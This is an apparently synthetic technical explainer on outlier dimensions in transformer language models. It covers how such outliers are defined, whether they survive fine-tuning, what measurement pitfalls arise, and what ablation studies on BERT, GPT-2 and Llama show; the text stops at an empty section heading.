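# Whether outlier dimensions survive the fine-tuning of language models, and what that shows about their role

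## What outlier dimensions are and why their survival matters

Outlier dimensions are a small number of positions in a language model's internal vectors where the values are far larger, or far more variable, than at most other positions. They appear in models as different as BERT, the text encoder Google released in 2018, and the large open-weight models of 2025. Engineers first encountered them as a problem for compression, because a few extreme values widen the range that a low-precision copy of a model has to cover, and the ordinary values then lose detail in the rounding. They also puzzled researchers who study how models work, because Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found in *BERT Busters* that BERT tolerates heavy pruning elsewhere but degrades badly without just two of these positions.

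Language models are usually trained in at least two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a huge body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it on something narrower, such as judging whether a film review is positive, or following instructions. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, reported that the outliers of pre-training are still outliers after fine-tuning, and argued that some models use them to store what they have learned about the task. These two claims need separate evidence. An outlier persists if the same position qualifies as an outlier before and after fine-tuning, even if the number of outliers, their size or their effect on the output changes completely.

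### Hidden vectors, the residual stream and normalisation

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called the hidden vector. BERT-base uses 768 numbers per token and Llama 3 8B uses 4,096. Each position in the list is called a dimension, or channel. Dimension 308 of BERT-base is the same position for every token in every layer, and fine-tuning doesn't change the numbering, so it makes sense to ask whether a dimension that stood out before fine-tuning still does afterwards.

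In most recent models a layer does not overwrite the hidden vector. It computes an adjustment and adds it on:

new vector = old vector + F(Norm(old vector))

F is either attention, which moves information between tokens, or a feed-forward computation on each token separately. The running sum is called the residual stream. An extreme value that an early layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer adds its opposite. Llama 2 7B makes 64 such additions, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that the fourth adds the extreme values and the sixty-second removes them.

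Norm is normalisation, which keeps the numbers entering each computation in a workable range. LayerNorm, the older version, first standardises: it subtracts the vector's mean μ and divides by its standard deviation σ. It then rescales each dimension j with two learned numbers:

y_j = γ_j · (x_j − μ)/σ + β_j

The multiplier γ_j is the gain of dimension j and is the same for every token. Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which skips subtracting the mean and divides the vector by its root mean square. BERT normalises after the addition, so its gains scale the hidden vector itself, whereas Llama's scale only the copy that goes into the next computation.

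A toy case with six dimensions and invented numbers shows what standing out can mean.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 9.0 | −0.1 | 7.1 |
| froze | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −4.0 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| early | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 6.9 |

Dimension 4 has a variance of about 29 across the three tokens, against roughly 0.2 or less for every other dimension. Dimension 6 is always large but hardly varies. A search for high variance therefore finds dimension 4 but misses dimension 6, while a search for consistently large values does the reverse.

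The table also shows that large entries make the other entries smaller after RMSNorm. The root mean square of the "river" vector is about 4.7, so RMSNorm shrinks the −0.5 in dimension 2 to about −0.11. If dimensions 4 and 6 were zero, the −0.5 would become about −2.

To find out what a dimension does, researchers usually ablate it. They set it to zero, or sometimes to its average, and see what gets worse.

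### Four objects under one name

Rudman and colleagues run a fine-tuned model over a set of sentences, take one vector per sentence, and count a dimension as an outlier when its variance is several times the average. They call the dimension with the highest variance the principal outlier dimension, which is dimension 4 in the toy table.

Kovaleva and colleagues instead look at the model's parameters, without feeding it any text. Their outliers are positions where the LayerNorm gain and shift are both extreme in many layers. In BERT-base, these are dimensions 308 and 381. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) explicitly distinguish parameters from hidden values. The extreme gain is part of the model and doesn't depend on the input, while the hidden value at the same index depends on the token being processed.

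Compression research focuses on channel-wise outliers, which occur in the inputs to the model's weight matrices. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, require such a channel to have a mean far above the overall mean and a small spread. Dimension 6 in the table fits this description, whereas a variance test selects dimensions with a large spread. Two papers can therefore both report on "outliers" in the same model without having any dimensions in common.

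Massive activations are narrower still, because these very large individual values occur in fixed dimensions but only at a few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named them in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,600, while the median value is 0.2.

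These tokens also attract attention. An attention head, one of the parallel units that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, assigns weights that must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is useful. Much of it goes to one token, usually the first, regardless of which token it is. This token is called an attention sink. According to Sun, Canziani and their co-authors, the extreme values dominate the vector at that position so much that normalisation turns it into nearly the same sparse vector in every text, and heads can learn to use this fixed vector as a default target. Sinks don't depend on values this extreme, though, since the same team trained models that kept their sinks with far smaller massive activations.

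These categories overlap in some models but not in others. Sun, Chen and their co-authors found 10 dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B that were large across many tokens, and none of them carried the massive activations. In the newer Qwen3-235B-A22B, however, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found that dimension 1423 holds a massive activation at the first token and is also unusually large at most other tokens. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which has a built-in substitute for attention sinks, shows no massive activations, yet some of its dimensions are still large at nearly every token. Evidence that one kind of outlier survives fine-tuning therefore doesn't show whether another kind does, even within a single model.

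### How a gain can create an outlier

Raman and colleagues investigated where channel-wise outliers come from by testing the two halves of the normalisation step, standardisation and multiplication by the gains. They first deleted the massive activations, which would otherwise have obscured the results, and then looked for outlier channels after each half. Only multiplication by the gains added any. For example, if a channel's standardised values are around 0.5 for every token, a gain of 10 raises them to around 5, turning an ordinary channel into an outlier in the input to the next computation.

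To test this, they changed the gains at the channels that came out of normalisation as outliers, setting each either to the average gain or to zero. Both changes reduced the number of outlier channels. Setting the gain to zero was almost certain to do this, because it removes the channel's signal altogether, so the result with the average gain is more informative. Changing the gains in this way also made the models considerably less accurate. They suggest fine-tuning the gains towards more even values instead.

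Gains are only part of the explanation. In the query matrix, one of the weight matrices inside attention, about 1% of the rows produce outlier channels from inputs that had none at that position. Replacing those rows with their averages raised LLaMA2-13B's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on Wikipedia text from 4.4 to about 775. Doing the same to randomly chosen rows left it at 4.4.

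A dimension that is an outlier in the residual stream may not be one after normalisation, and vice versa. Qiu and colleagues found that dimensions with large values in the stream have very small normalisation gains, in one example 0.006 against an average of 1. Such a dimension raises the root mean square, which shrinks the other dimensions, and its own small gain then almost removes it from the layer's input. Raman and colleagues describe the reverse, a channel of ordinary size that its gain makes large. Researchers who record hidden vectors therefore identify different outliers from those who record layer inputs, and because fine-tuning can adjust the gains, it could change one set of outliers without changing the other.

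### Three readings of what outliers are for

On the by-product reading, outliers are a side effect of how people build and train transformers. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, note that every computation reads from the residual stream through a full matrix of weights, so one could rotate the stream, rotate the matrices to match, and get the same outputs from different coordinates. Given this symmetry, a large feature should spread over all d coordinates, with about 1/√d of its size in each. Large features instead concentrate in a few coordinates, so something must break the symmetry. They ruled out LayerNorm and rounding error, and provisionally blamed Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales each parameter's update by that parameter's own gradient history. A follow-up posted on LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged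 basis in transformer*, reports that language models trained with plain gradient descent show no special coordinates, though its experiments used a model of only 12 million parameters.

In an older version of the by-product idea, outliers come from the architecture. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) traced outliers in BERT and RoBERTa to the embeddings that mark a token's place in the sentence. Kovaleva and colleagues set the suspected embedding entries to zero and still saw the distortion, which weakens this explanation for BERT.

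Chance seems to determine which coordinates become outliers. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three training runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in their random seed. The runs had none of their top three massive-activation channels in common. Within a single run, though, the eventual top three were in place by about step 4,000 of 143,000. In a smaller model, the peak size of the activations depended on weight decay, a training setting that steadily pulls the weights towards zero. The peak was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the weight decay, so quadrupling the decay about halved the peak.

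If outliers are by-products, a change of task should leave their positions alone because nothing pushes them elsewhere. Caples, who worked on the LessWrong experiments, similarly guessed in a comment that special coordinates created by Adam would survive a switch to plain gradient descent, which treats all directions alike and so would not undo them. If outliers are by-products, their sizes should also drift with the learning rate and weight decay, and have no regular relation to the content of the task.

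On the general-mechanism reading, outliers do a job that isn't tied to any particular task. Researchers have proposed several such jobs. Sun, Chen and their co-authors argue that massive activations act as constant bias terms, because replacing them with their average values changes almost nothing, while setting them to zero ruins the model's performance. An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, compared that idea with two others and favoured context-dependent scaling, in which outliers let an attention head reduce its output when little needs to be added. Qiu and colleagues extend the scaling idea to normalisation, as in the "river" example. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied the last layer and found that in five of eight models, its outliers constantly push predictions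 towards common words such as "the", and the other dimensions must outweigh that push when a rarer word fits.

If outlier dimensions act as a bias or a scaling device, they should keep doing so after a change of task, and ablating them should hurt unrelated tasks alike. If they make the model favor common words, whether they survive should depend on the task. That preference still helps a model that has learned to follow instructions, because it continues to write text. It doesn't help a classifier whose new output layer chooses only between "positive" and "negative", so there the same dimensions should either lose their importance or take on a different function.

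Rudman and colleagues defend the task-knowledge reading for some of the models they tested. On this reading, fine-tuning adapts the existing outlier dimensions to store what the model learns about the new task. The outlier dimensions should again keep their positions, but their values should change in a way that tracks the task's labels. After training on film reviews, for example, an outlier dimension's values should differ between positive and negative reviews more clearly than they did before. After training on a different task, the same dimension should separate that task's labels instead.

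The readings can each be partly true. *S2D* (2026), a paper on making models easier to compress, argues that the dominant directions in a model's weights carry meaning, while their extreme magnitudes are mostly an accident of the optimiser. A dimension could likewise become large by accident early in pre-training and later become a convenient place to encode a label.

### What persistence can and cannot settle

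Persistence rules out the possibility that each task creates its own outliers from scratch. If each task did, fine-tuned copies of one base model would share outlier positions no more often than models from separate pre-training runs, which shared none in the Pythia comparison. If outliers widely failed to persist, that would be strong evidence against their being a general mechanism, since the model would have lost something it supposedly needs for every text.

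But under all three readings, we would expect outlier dimensions to have the same positions after fine-tuning as before, so finding them there does little to distinguish the readings. They might stay in place simply because fine-tuning is short compared with pre-training and starts from weights in which the large coordinates are already settled. A surviving dimension also may not be necessary for the task, since BERT recovers most of its accuracy when researchers disable its outliers before fine-tuning instead of after. We can distinguish the readings by comparing a surviving dimension's values on the new task's inputs with the values it took before fine-tuning, and by testing what goes wrong when the dimension is disabled.

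## How survival is measured, and what small updates alone would produce

Whether an outlier dimension survives fine-tuning depends partly on the rule used to define an outlier, and researchers have used at least five. A dimension can stop qualifying because its own values shrank, or because values elsewhere grew and raised the threshold.

### Five thresholds

Rudman and colleagues count a dimension as an outlier if its variance across a task's validation sentences is at least 5 times the average for all dimensions. At most 153 of 768 dimensions can pass, because 154 would together have more variance than all 768. Doubling every value doesn't change which dimensions pass, because it quadruples both the individual variances and their average.

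They credit this definition to earlier work on BERT, including that of Kovaleva and colleagues, whose own rule is quite different. It counts a dimension as an outlier if its LayerNorm gain and shift both lie at least 3 standard deviations from the layer's mean in at least half of the layers. Kovaleva and colleagues lowered the requirement to a third of the layers for BERT-large and to 2 standard deviations for RoBERTa, so the outlier counts for those two models aren't comparable with the counts for the others.

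Dettmers and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, use an absolute threshold, counting a dimension as an outlier if it reaches a magnitude of at least 6.0 in at least 25% of the layers and at 6% or more of the token positions. The 6.0 came from their work on running models in 8-bit arithmetic, where predictions stopped getting worse once they kept every dimension with values that large in 16-bit precision. They chose the two percentages so that their smallest model, with 125 million parameters, would have exactly one outlier, so that count is not evidence about that model. A larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, produces about 150,000 values of that magnitude or more in a sequence of 2,048 tokens, all in the same 6 dimensions.

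An absolute threshold can mislead when fine-tuning changes the scale of all hidden values. If every value grew by 50%, a dimension at 4.5 would rise to 6.75 and count as an outlier, although it would stand out no more than before.

Sun, Chen and colleagues use both an absolute and a relative threshold for massive activations. A value must exceed 100 and be at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in its hidden state. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this test to 24 recent models, using the median within a single token's vector, and 4 failed. Three of these, all from the Qwen3.5 family, have fairly small values throughout. The fourth, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reaches 7,968 but fails because the median in the same vector is 13.9, which makes the ratio about 570, whereas a median of 7 would have put it above 1,000.

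Chen and his co-authors prefer to report the maximum, the largest absolute value anywhere in the model. This suits engineers who need to know what range of numbers their hardware has to handle. But two models can have the same maximum in different dimensions, so the maximum can show whether outliers grew or shrank, but not whether the same dimensions remained outliers.

### Measuring overlap

Once a rule has produced a list of outliers before fine-tuning (P) and another list afterwards (F), there are two common ways to compare them:

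recall = (number of dimensions in both P and F) / (number in P)

Jaccard overlap = (number in both P and F) / (number in P or F or both)

Recall is the share of the original outliers that still qualify after fine-tuning, so new outliers don't affect it. Jaccard overlap falls when an old outlier disappears or a new one appears. The difference between the two measures is large when the original list is short.

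| Before | After | Recall | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 outliers | The same 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 outliers | The same 2 and 3 new ones | 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 outliers | The same 2 and 60 new ones | 1 | 0.03 |
| 2 outliers | 1 of the 2, nothing new | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the third row, every original outlier survived, but the Jaccard overlap between the two lists is very low. Reporting only recall would suggest perfect persistence, while reporting only the overlap would suggest that fine-tuning had replaced the outliers. Both numbers are correct, and a study needs to report both, along with the length of each list.

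The third row resembles BERT in the experiments of Rudman and colleagues, who count 2 outliers before fine-tuning and 62 after. But the 62 include every dimension that qualified in at least one of 20 runs. These runs covered 5 tasks with 4 random seeds each, where the seed sets chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. Suppose each run kept the original 2 outliers and added 3 that no other run added. Each run would then have 5 outliers, and the pooled list would have 62. The Jaccard overlap with the original outliers would be 0.40 in every run but 0.03 for the pooled list. Pooling can also raise recall, because an original outlier needs to qualify in only one of the 20 runs.

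The same team measures how often a dimension recurs by its occurrence rate, the share of the 20 runs, across all tasks and seeds, in which it is an outlier. The rate is calculated from the fine-tuned models alone, so a dimension that became an outlier only during fine-tuning could still score 100%. A high rate is therefore evidence of persistence only if the dimension was already an outlier in the original model.

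Hit rate is a measure from compression research. In *Quaff*, Huang and Wu (2025) list outlier channels before fine-tuning, then check which channels are outliers as training proceeds. The hit rate is the share of outlier channels detected during training that were already on the list. They report rates above 90% for Phi-3 with a list budget of about 5%.

A randomly chosen 5% of channels would have an expected hit rate of 5%, so 90% is far above chance. But the hit rate doesn't penalize listing channels that never act as outliers, so a list of every channel would score 100%. The chance level also varies within the model, because Huang and Wu use shorter lists for matrices with few outliers and longer ones for matrices with many. Their example of a detection rule also leaves unclear what counted as an outlier. As printed, it requires a channel's largest value to exceed 100 times the largest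 value in the whole set of activations, which is impossible. They presumably meant 100 times some typical value.

### How one dimension can disqualify others

The variance rule has a side effect in models with one enormous outlier. When Rudman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, the variance of its principal outlier dimension averaged 3,511.82, up from 619.18 in the pre-trained model. GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, so after fine-tuning this one dimension adds

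3,511.82 / 768 ≈ 4.57

to the average variance. Since the threshold is 5 times the average, every other dimension needs a variance of at least 22.9 to qualify, even if all the rest contribute nothing to the average. Before fine-tuning the same calculation gives 4.0. A dimension with a variance of 10 could therefore have qualified before fine-tuning and failed afterwards without changing at all. It would look like an outlier that didn't persist.

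This matters more when one dimension holds a large share of the total variance. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the most variable dimension holds about 9% of the total variance on average across the models it covers, with a range from 1% to 17%. Leaving that dimension out of the average would lower the threshold by the same percentage, which would affect only borderline cases. In GPT-2 the effect could be much larger. Basing the threshold on the median variance would avoid the problem, because a single extreme value hardly moves a median.

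### How much an unchanged model disagrees with itself

Two lists of outliers from the same model can differ even without fine-tuning, because different text produces different values. Some disagreement between a base model and its fine-tuned version is therefore expected, and a study needs to estimate how much to expect.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HiFA4*, measured how much the channels with the largest values overlap between prompts in five unchanged models, including Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They gave each model eight prompts, among them code, mathematics, dialogue and stories. For each prompt, they listed the 5% of channels with the largest values in the first layer, and they computed the Jaccard overlap for all 28 pairs of prompts. The average overlap ranged from 0.68 for Gemma 2 9B to 0.89 for Mistral 7B, which means that two lists of equal length shared about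 81% to 94% of their channels. Two random lists of 5% would have an overlap of roughly 0.03.

So if a study runs a base model on one set of texts and its fine-tuned version on another, a Jaccard overlap of 0.7 may be due entirely to the change of text. The figure is only a rough guide for hidden vectors, however, because Dong and his co-authors studied attention keys, the vectors that an attention head compares with a query to determine which tokens it draws on.

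The disagreement probably comes mostly from the weaker entries on the lists. In Qwen3-8B, channel 51 of the first layer's keys has a normalisation gain of about 34, while the layer's average is 2.87. This gain applies to every token of every prompt, so the channel should be on all eight lists. Yet the model's average overlap is only 0.71. A rule that always takes the top 5% fills the list after the few clear outliers with channels that barely beat the next candidates, and small changes can swap these for others. What happened to the strongest outliers is therefore better evidence of persistence than what happened to the whole list.

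Magnitudes also vary with the text. Chen and colleagues repeatedly measured the maximum activation of four models on random subsets of their text collection. The standard deviation was up to 10.1% of the mean with subsets of 1,000 samples, and up to 8.2% with 2,000. If researchers measured a model on different text before and after fine-tuning, a 5% rise in the maximum would be well within this variation.

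### What inherited weights would produce

Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights, in which the outlier positions are already visible, so there is no reason to believe the obvious null hypothesis that it puts outliers in random positions. That hypothesis is also too easy to reject. If a run ended with 5 outliers placed at random among 768 dimensions, the chance that they included both of BERT's original two would be about 1 in 29,000, so almost any result would show more survival than random placement predicts.

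In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) find outlier dimensions in the weights, without running any text through the models. For each dimension of the residual stream, they compute the overall size of the attention weights that read from it or write to it, and mark the dimensions more than 4 standard deviations above the mean. In BERT, dimension 381 stands out in the key matrices of 8 of the 12 layers, and dimension 308 in the output matrices of 8. In LLaMA2-7B, dimension 2533, one of the two that carry massive activations, stands out in the query matrices of all 32 layers. Because these patterns are in the weights, any copy of the weights has them too. Dewage and his co-authors call such dimensions "persistent", but they mean that a dimension recurs in at least three layers, not that it survives training.

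A better null hypothesis is that fine-tuning changes the weights by small amounts and nothing in the task favours the existing outliers. The size of the changes depends on the optimiser. Adam scales each update by the weight's own gradient history, so a weight usually moves by about the learning rate or less at each step, whatever the gradient's size. After N steps, it has moved by at most about N times the learning rate if every step went in the same direction, and by closer to √N times the learning rate if the steps went up and down at random.

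Rudman and colleagues report their learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of epochs (passes through the training data), but they don't name the optimiser. If they used Adam with a constant learning rate, their settings give these distances for RTE, their smallest task (about 2,500 training examples), and SST-2, the film-review task (about 67,000).

| Model and task | Learning rate | Steps | All steps in one direction | Steps in random directions |
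|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, RTE | 0.00001 | 234 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 0.00001 | about 6,300 | 0.06 | 0.0008 |
| BERT, RTE | 0.00003 | 156 | 0.005 | 0.0004 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 0.00003 | about 4,200 | 0.13 | 0.002 |

These distances are negligible for a very large gain. A gain of 34, like the one in Qwen3-8B, would need about 3 million steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 to fall to the layer's average, even if every step lowered it. An outlier that depends on such a gain will survive ordinary fine-tuning whether or not it helps with the new task.

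An update of a given size changes a small gain proportionally more than a large one. Adding 0.06 to the gain of 0.006 that Qiu and colleagues found would make it eleven times larger, so much more of that dimension would reach the layer's computation. Starting from pretrained weights therefore preserves some outliers better than others.

There is also a more general problem with inferring small effects from small weight changes. Each value in a hidden vector comes from a sum over many weights. Suppose a dimension receives input from 768 values, each of size 1, and fine-tuning changes each of the 768 weights by 0.01 in the direction that matches the sign of its input. The changes add up:

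768 × 0.01 × 1 ≈ 7.7

If the signs of the changes were unrelated to the signs of the inputs, the total shift would typically be only about 0.28. But training coordinates the changes, because the weights' gradients all come from the same error. Changing a weight by 0.01 takes at least 1,000 steps at GPT-2's learning rate. That is possible on SST-2 but not on RTE, where the same calculation gives a total shift of at most about 1.8.

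Such a shift can also turn an ordinary dimension into an outlier. If the shift is the same for every sentence, it changes the dimension's mean but not its variance. But if training pushes the dimension up by 7.7 for positive reviews and down by 7.7 for negative ones, and the two are equally common, the shift alone produces a variance of about 59, which is above even GPT-2's raised outlier threshold of 22.9.

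The small-update hypothesis therefore predicts high recall, because nothing removes the old outliers. It doesn't predict high Jaccard overlap or stable sizes, because new outliers can appear and existing ones can grow or shrink. Losing outliers after a short run would be surprising, and so would a new outlier that appeared in the same dimension for every task and seed, although the starting weights might make that dimension easy to enlarge.

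One study suggests that fine-tuning changes a few dimensions much more than the rest. In *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (2023), Zhang, Liu and Shao restricted fine-tuning to a small set of directions. A few dimensions showed abnormal spikes in every layer when the directions suited the task, but not when they were random. Setting the spiking dimensions to zero clearly reduced accuracy on standard language tasks, while doing the same to random dimensions did not. Training in random directions shouldn't erase outliers already in the pre-trained weights, so the spikes probably reflect changes made by fine-tuning. If so, those changes are larger than the small-update hypothesis assumes. They would support the task-knowledge reading only if the spiking dimensions were the original outliers and the changes depended on the labels.

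### Why cosine similarity can hide changes

Some researchers compare whole hidden vectors before and after fine-tuning instead of listing outliers. They usually use cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones.

A single large coordinate can dominate it. Take two vectors of 768 dimensions that both have a value of 100 in one coordinate. The other 767 coordinates are all 1 or −1, with the signs in one vector unrelated to those in the other. The shared coordinate contributes 10,000 to the dot product and the others cancel out on average, while the squared length of each vector is 10,767. The expected cosine similarity is

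10,000 / 10,767 ≈ 0.93

although the vectors have nothing in common in 767 of their 768 coordinates. Without the shared coordinate, the expected cosine is 0. If the shared value were 10, it would be 0.12, and if it were 1,000, it would be 0.999. At the first token of LLaMA2-7B, with its massive activations, almost everything else in the vector could change without any visible effect on the cosine.

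Models differ greatly in how much a few directions can dominate cosine similarity. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measures how many principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most, account for most of the variance. In models with very large activations in the middle layers, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, one or two components account for 50% to 90% of the variance at those layers. In models whose activations grow gradually, such as Llama 3 8B, it takes hundreds. So the same cosine similarity can mean that nearly the whole vector stayed the same in one model, but that only a couple of directions did in another.

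*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) gives an example of how far raw cosine similarity can diverge from a finer measure. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B IT, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, on logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools, using 2,000 training examples for each of the first three tasks and 50 for the last. At the three layers Chopra examined, the cosine similarity between the hidden vectors for held-out examples before and after training never fell below 0.960.

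Chopra then passed the same vectors through sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of features, many of which people can interpret. The autoencoders came from the model before fine-tuning and stayed fixed. The cosine similarity between the resulting lists of active features was lowest at layer 22 after training on logical inference, at 0.557, compared with 0.960 for the original vectors. At layer 7, for the same task, it was 0.874, compared with 0.996 for the original vectors.

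This shows that a high raw cosine doesn't prove that little has changed, but it isn't evidence about outlier dimensions. Chopra doesn't identify which coordinates have extreme values or recompute the cosine without them. The paper's "outlier directions" are instead directions of change that switch an unusually large number of autoencoder features on or off. Outliers may well have kept the raw cosine high. Chen and colleagues found a maximum of about 246,000 in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and about 696,000 in the 27-billion-parameter version, but they didn't test the smaller model that Chopra used.

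The gap could also have arisen without outliers. A cosine of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees, and the part of the new vector at right angles to the old one is 28% of the new vector's length. The autoencoder features switch on only above a threshold, so a modest shift can turn some on and others off. One could separate the two explanations by limiting the most extreme coordinates and comparing again. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* does a similar test, clipping the five most variable dimensions to within 3 standard deviations and then recomputing its own measures. For cosine similarity, one would also have to subtract each dimension's mean, because a coordinate that is always large raises the cosine even if it hardly varies.

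### Controls for a persuasive test

A fine-tuned model has to be compared with the exact checkpoint it was fine-tuned from. Kovaleva and colleagues noticed that two published copies of BERT-base, one from Google and one from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, have outliers in different places and with opposite signs. Comparing a model fine-tuned from one copy with the other copy would give the false impression that fine-tuning had moved the outliers. The same team pre-trained its own BERT-medium and found one outlier, at dimension 417, while the published BERT-medium has two, both at other dimensions. Separate pre-training runs like these show how much overlap to expect between models that share an architecture but not their weights.

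Researchers should then run both models on the same text and record the same layer at the same point relative to normalisation. They should list each run's outliers separately before pooling them, and report what happened to the strongest ones as well as to the full list. Repeating the measurement on an unchanged model with a second sample of text shows how much of the difference is noise.

The most direct test of the small-update hypothesis is to fine-tune on the same sentences with the labels shuffled. The optimiser and number of steps stay the same, but the labels no longer have any real relation to the sentences for the model to learn. If the original outliers survive equally well, their survival does not depend on the task. A second test would add random changes to the weights, matched in size to the real changes in each matrix, to show what changes of that size do when training does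 not coordinate them. Rudman and his co-authors report neither test.

Varying how far the weights can move also helps. An outlier was almost certain to survive 234 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. Its survival would be more informative after a long run at a much higher rate, especially if the other large weights had changed substantially by then. A stricter test is to set an outlier's gain and shift to zero before fine-tuning and see whether training restores them. If the dimension becomes an outlier again, inheritance can't explain it, although the attention weights that read from it and write to it would still favour that position. Kovaleva and her co-authors disabled BERT's outliers before fine-tuning, but they report accuracy, not whether the outliers grew back.

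Survival alone doesn't show whether a dimension does anything. To test that, researchers need to disable it and compare the damage with that from disabling the same number of other dimensions. Dettmers and colleagues found that removing at most 7 outlier dimensions raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while removing 7 random ones raised it by 0.1%. Random dimensions are a weak comparison because zeroing a value of 60 changes a vector far more than zeroing a value of 0.5. A fairer test would change the other dimensions by the same total amount. To show that the outlier carries knowledge of the new task in particular, researchers would also have to disable it in the model before fine-tuning and show that fine-tuning increased the damage on the task more than the damage on unrelated text.

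## What the dimensions do before fine-tuning

A pre-trained model gets worse when researchers switch off its outlier dimensions, which is the main evidence that these dimensions do anything. How much worse it gets depends on the model and on how many layers they change.

### Switching off two dimensions of BERT

Kovaleva and colleagues disabled a dimension by setting its LayerNorm gain and shift to zero at the output of every layer. Disabling one dimension of BERT-base this way changes 24 of its roughly 110 million parameters. They first tested BERT on its pre-training task, filling in masked words. Disabling dimensions 308 and 381 together raised the loss (the average penalty for its predictions) on Wikipedia text from 2.30 to 4.53, which raised perplexity from about 10 to about 93. When they disabled two randomly chosen dimensions instead, the loss averaged 2.31 over 1,000 draws.

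The damage was greater in RoBERTa, Facebook's retrained version of BERT. Disabling two dimensions raised its loss from 1.99 to 7.85, and it began replacing even unmasked words with nonsense. Four other versions of BERT and three related models (ELECTRA, XLNet and BART) also got worse. GPT-2 hardly changed when the team disabled one dimension, but its perplexity rose more than 300-fold when they disabled six.

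The damage was greatest when the team disabled the same positions in every layer, so large parameters alone don't explain it. When they disabled the 24 largest gains in BERT-base wherever they occurred, together with their shifts, the loss reached only 2.74. Choosing the 24 largest shifts instead gave 3.42. In a blog post about *BERT Busters*, its co-author Anna Rogers suggests that earlier pruning studies missed the effect because ordinary pruning rarely removes one position throughout a model. Disabling the outliers in the last layer alone did not disrupt BERT.

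The team then fine-tuned BERT-base on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, and disabled the dimensions either before or after fine-tuning. The table shows the changes, in points, for five of the tasks.

| Task | Full model | 308 off after | 381 off after | Both off after | Two random off after | Both off before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B (similarity of two sentences) | 88.8 | −23.4 | −4.4 | −44.1 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
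| CoLA (grammaticality) | 56.8 | −2.2 | −22.2 | −32.3 | −0.5 | −2.9 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 84.1 | −2.2 | −13.7 | −27.9 | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 92.5 | −0.6 | −3.4 | −20.8 | +0.1 | −1.7 |
| RTE (implication, small data set) | 61.7 | −7.2 | −5.0 | −10.0 | +0.5 | −0.7 |

On film reviews, BERT's score falls by 4.0 points when the two dimensions are disabled separately but by 20.8 when they are disabled together. BERT can apparently perform well with either one disabled, but not both, so disabling one outlier at a time would badly underestimate what the pair contributes. The small loss on RTE is also misleading, because the full model scores only about 12 points above chance on that task.

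The team expected the recovery in the last column, because even a BERT with random weights learns these tasks fairly well. The recovery shows that a classifier can do without the outliers if they are missing from the start of fine-tuning, but not that they did nothing in the pre-trained model.

Puccetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with five fine-tuning runs per task and confirmed the damage, but its size varied widely between runs. With dimension 308 disabled, the STS-B score averaged 56.9 with a standard deviation of 17.4 points, although every run began from the same pre-trained weights. Fine-tuning thus seems to affect how heavily a model depends on an outlier that was already there. Their definition of an outlier also requires that disabling it does at least five times more damage on MNLI than disabling other dimensions, so a dimension would stop being an outlier if fine-tuning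 made disabling it harmless, even if its gain and shift stayed the same.

Outliers appear early in pre-training. When Kovaleva and her co-authors trained a BERT-medium from scratch, the gains and shifts began to diverge after about 50,000 steps, roughly when the model's predictions started to improve. Puccetti and his co-authors point out that the warm-up, the initial phase in which the learning rate rises, ended at the same time, so the outliers may not have caused the improvement. They examined a larger BERT with published checkpoints up to 2 million steps and found the same two outliers, dimensions 218 and 674, at every checkpoint. Disabling 218 clearly reduced MNLI accuracy from step 80,000 onwards, while disabling 674 alone did not.

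### Token frequency and attention

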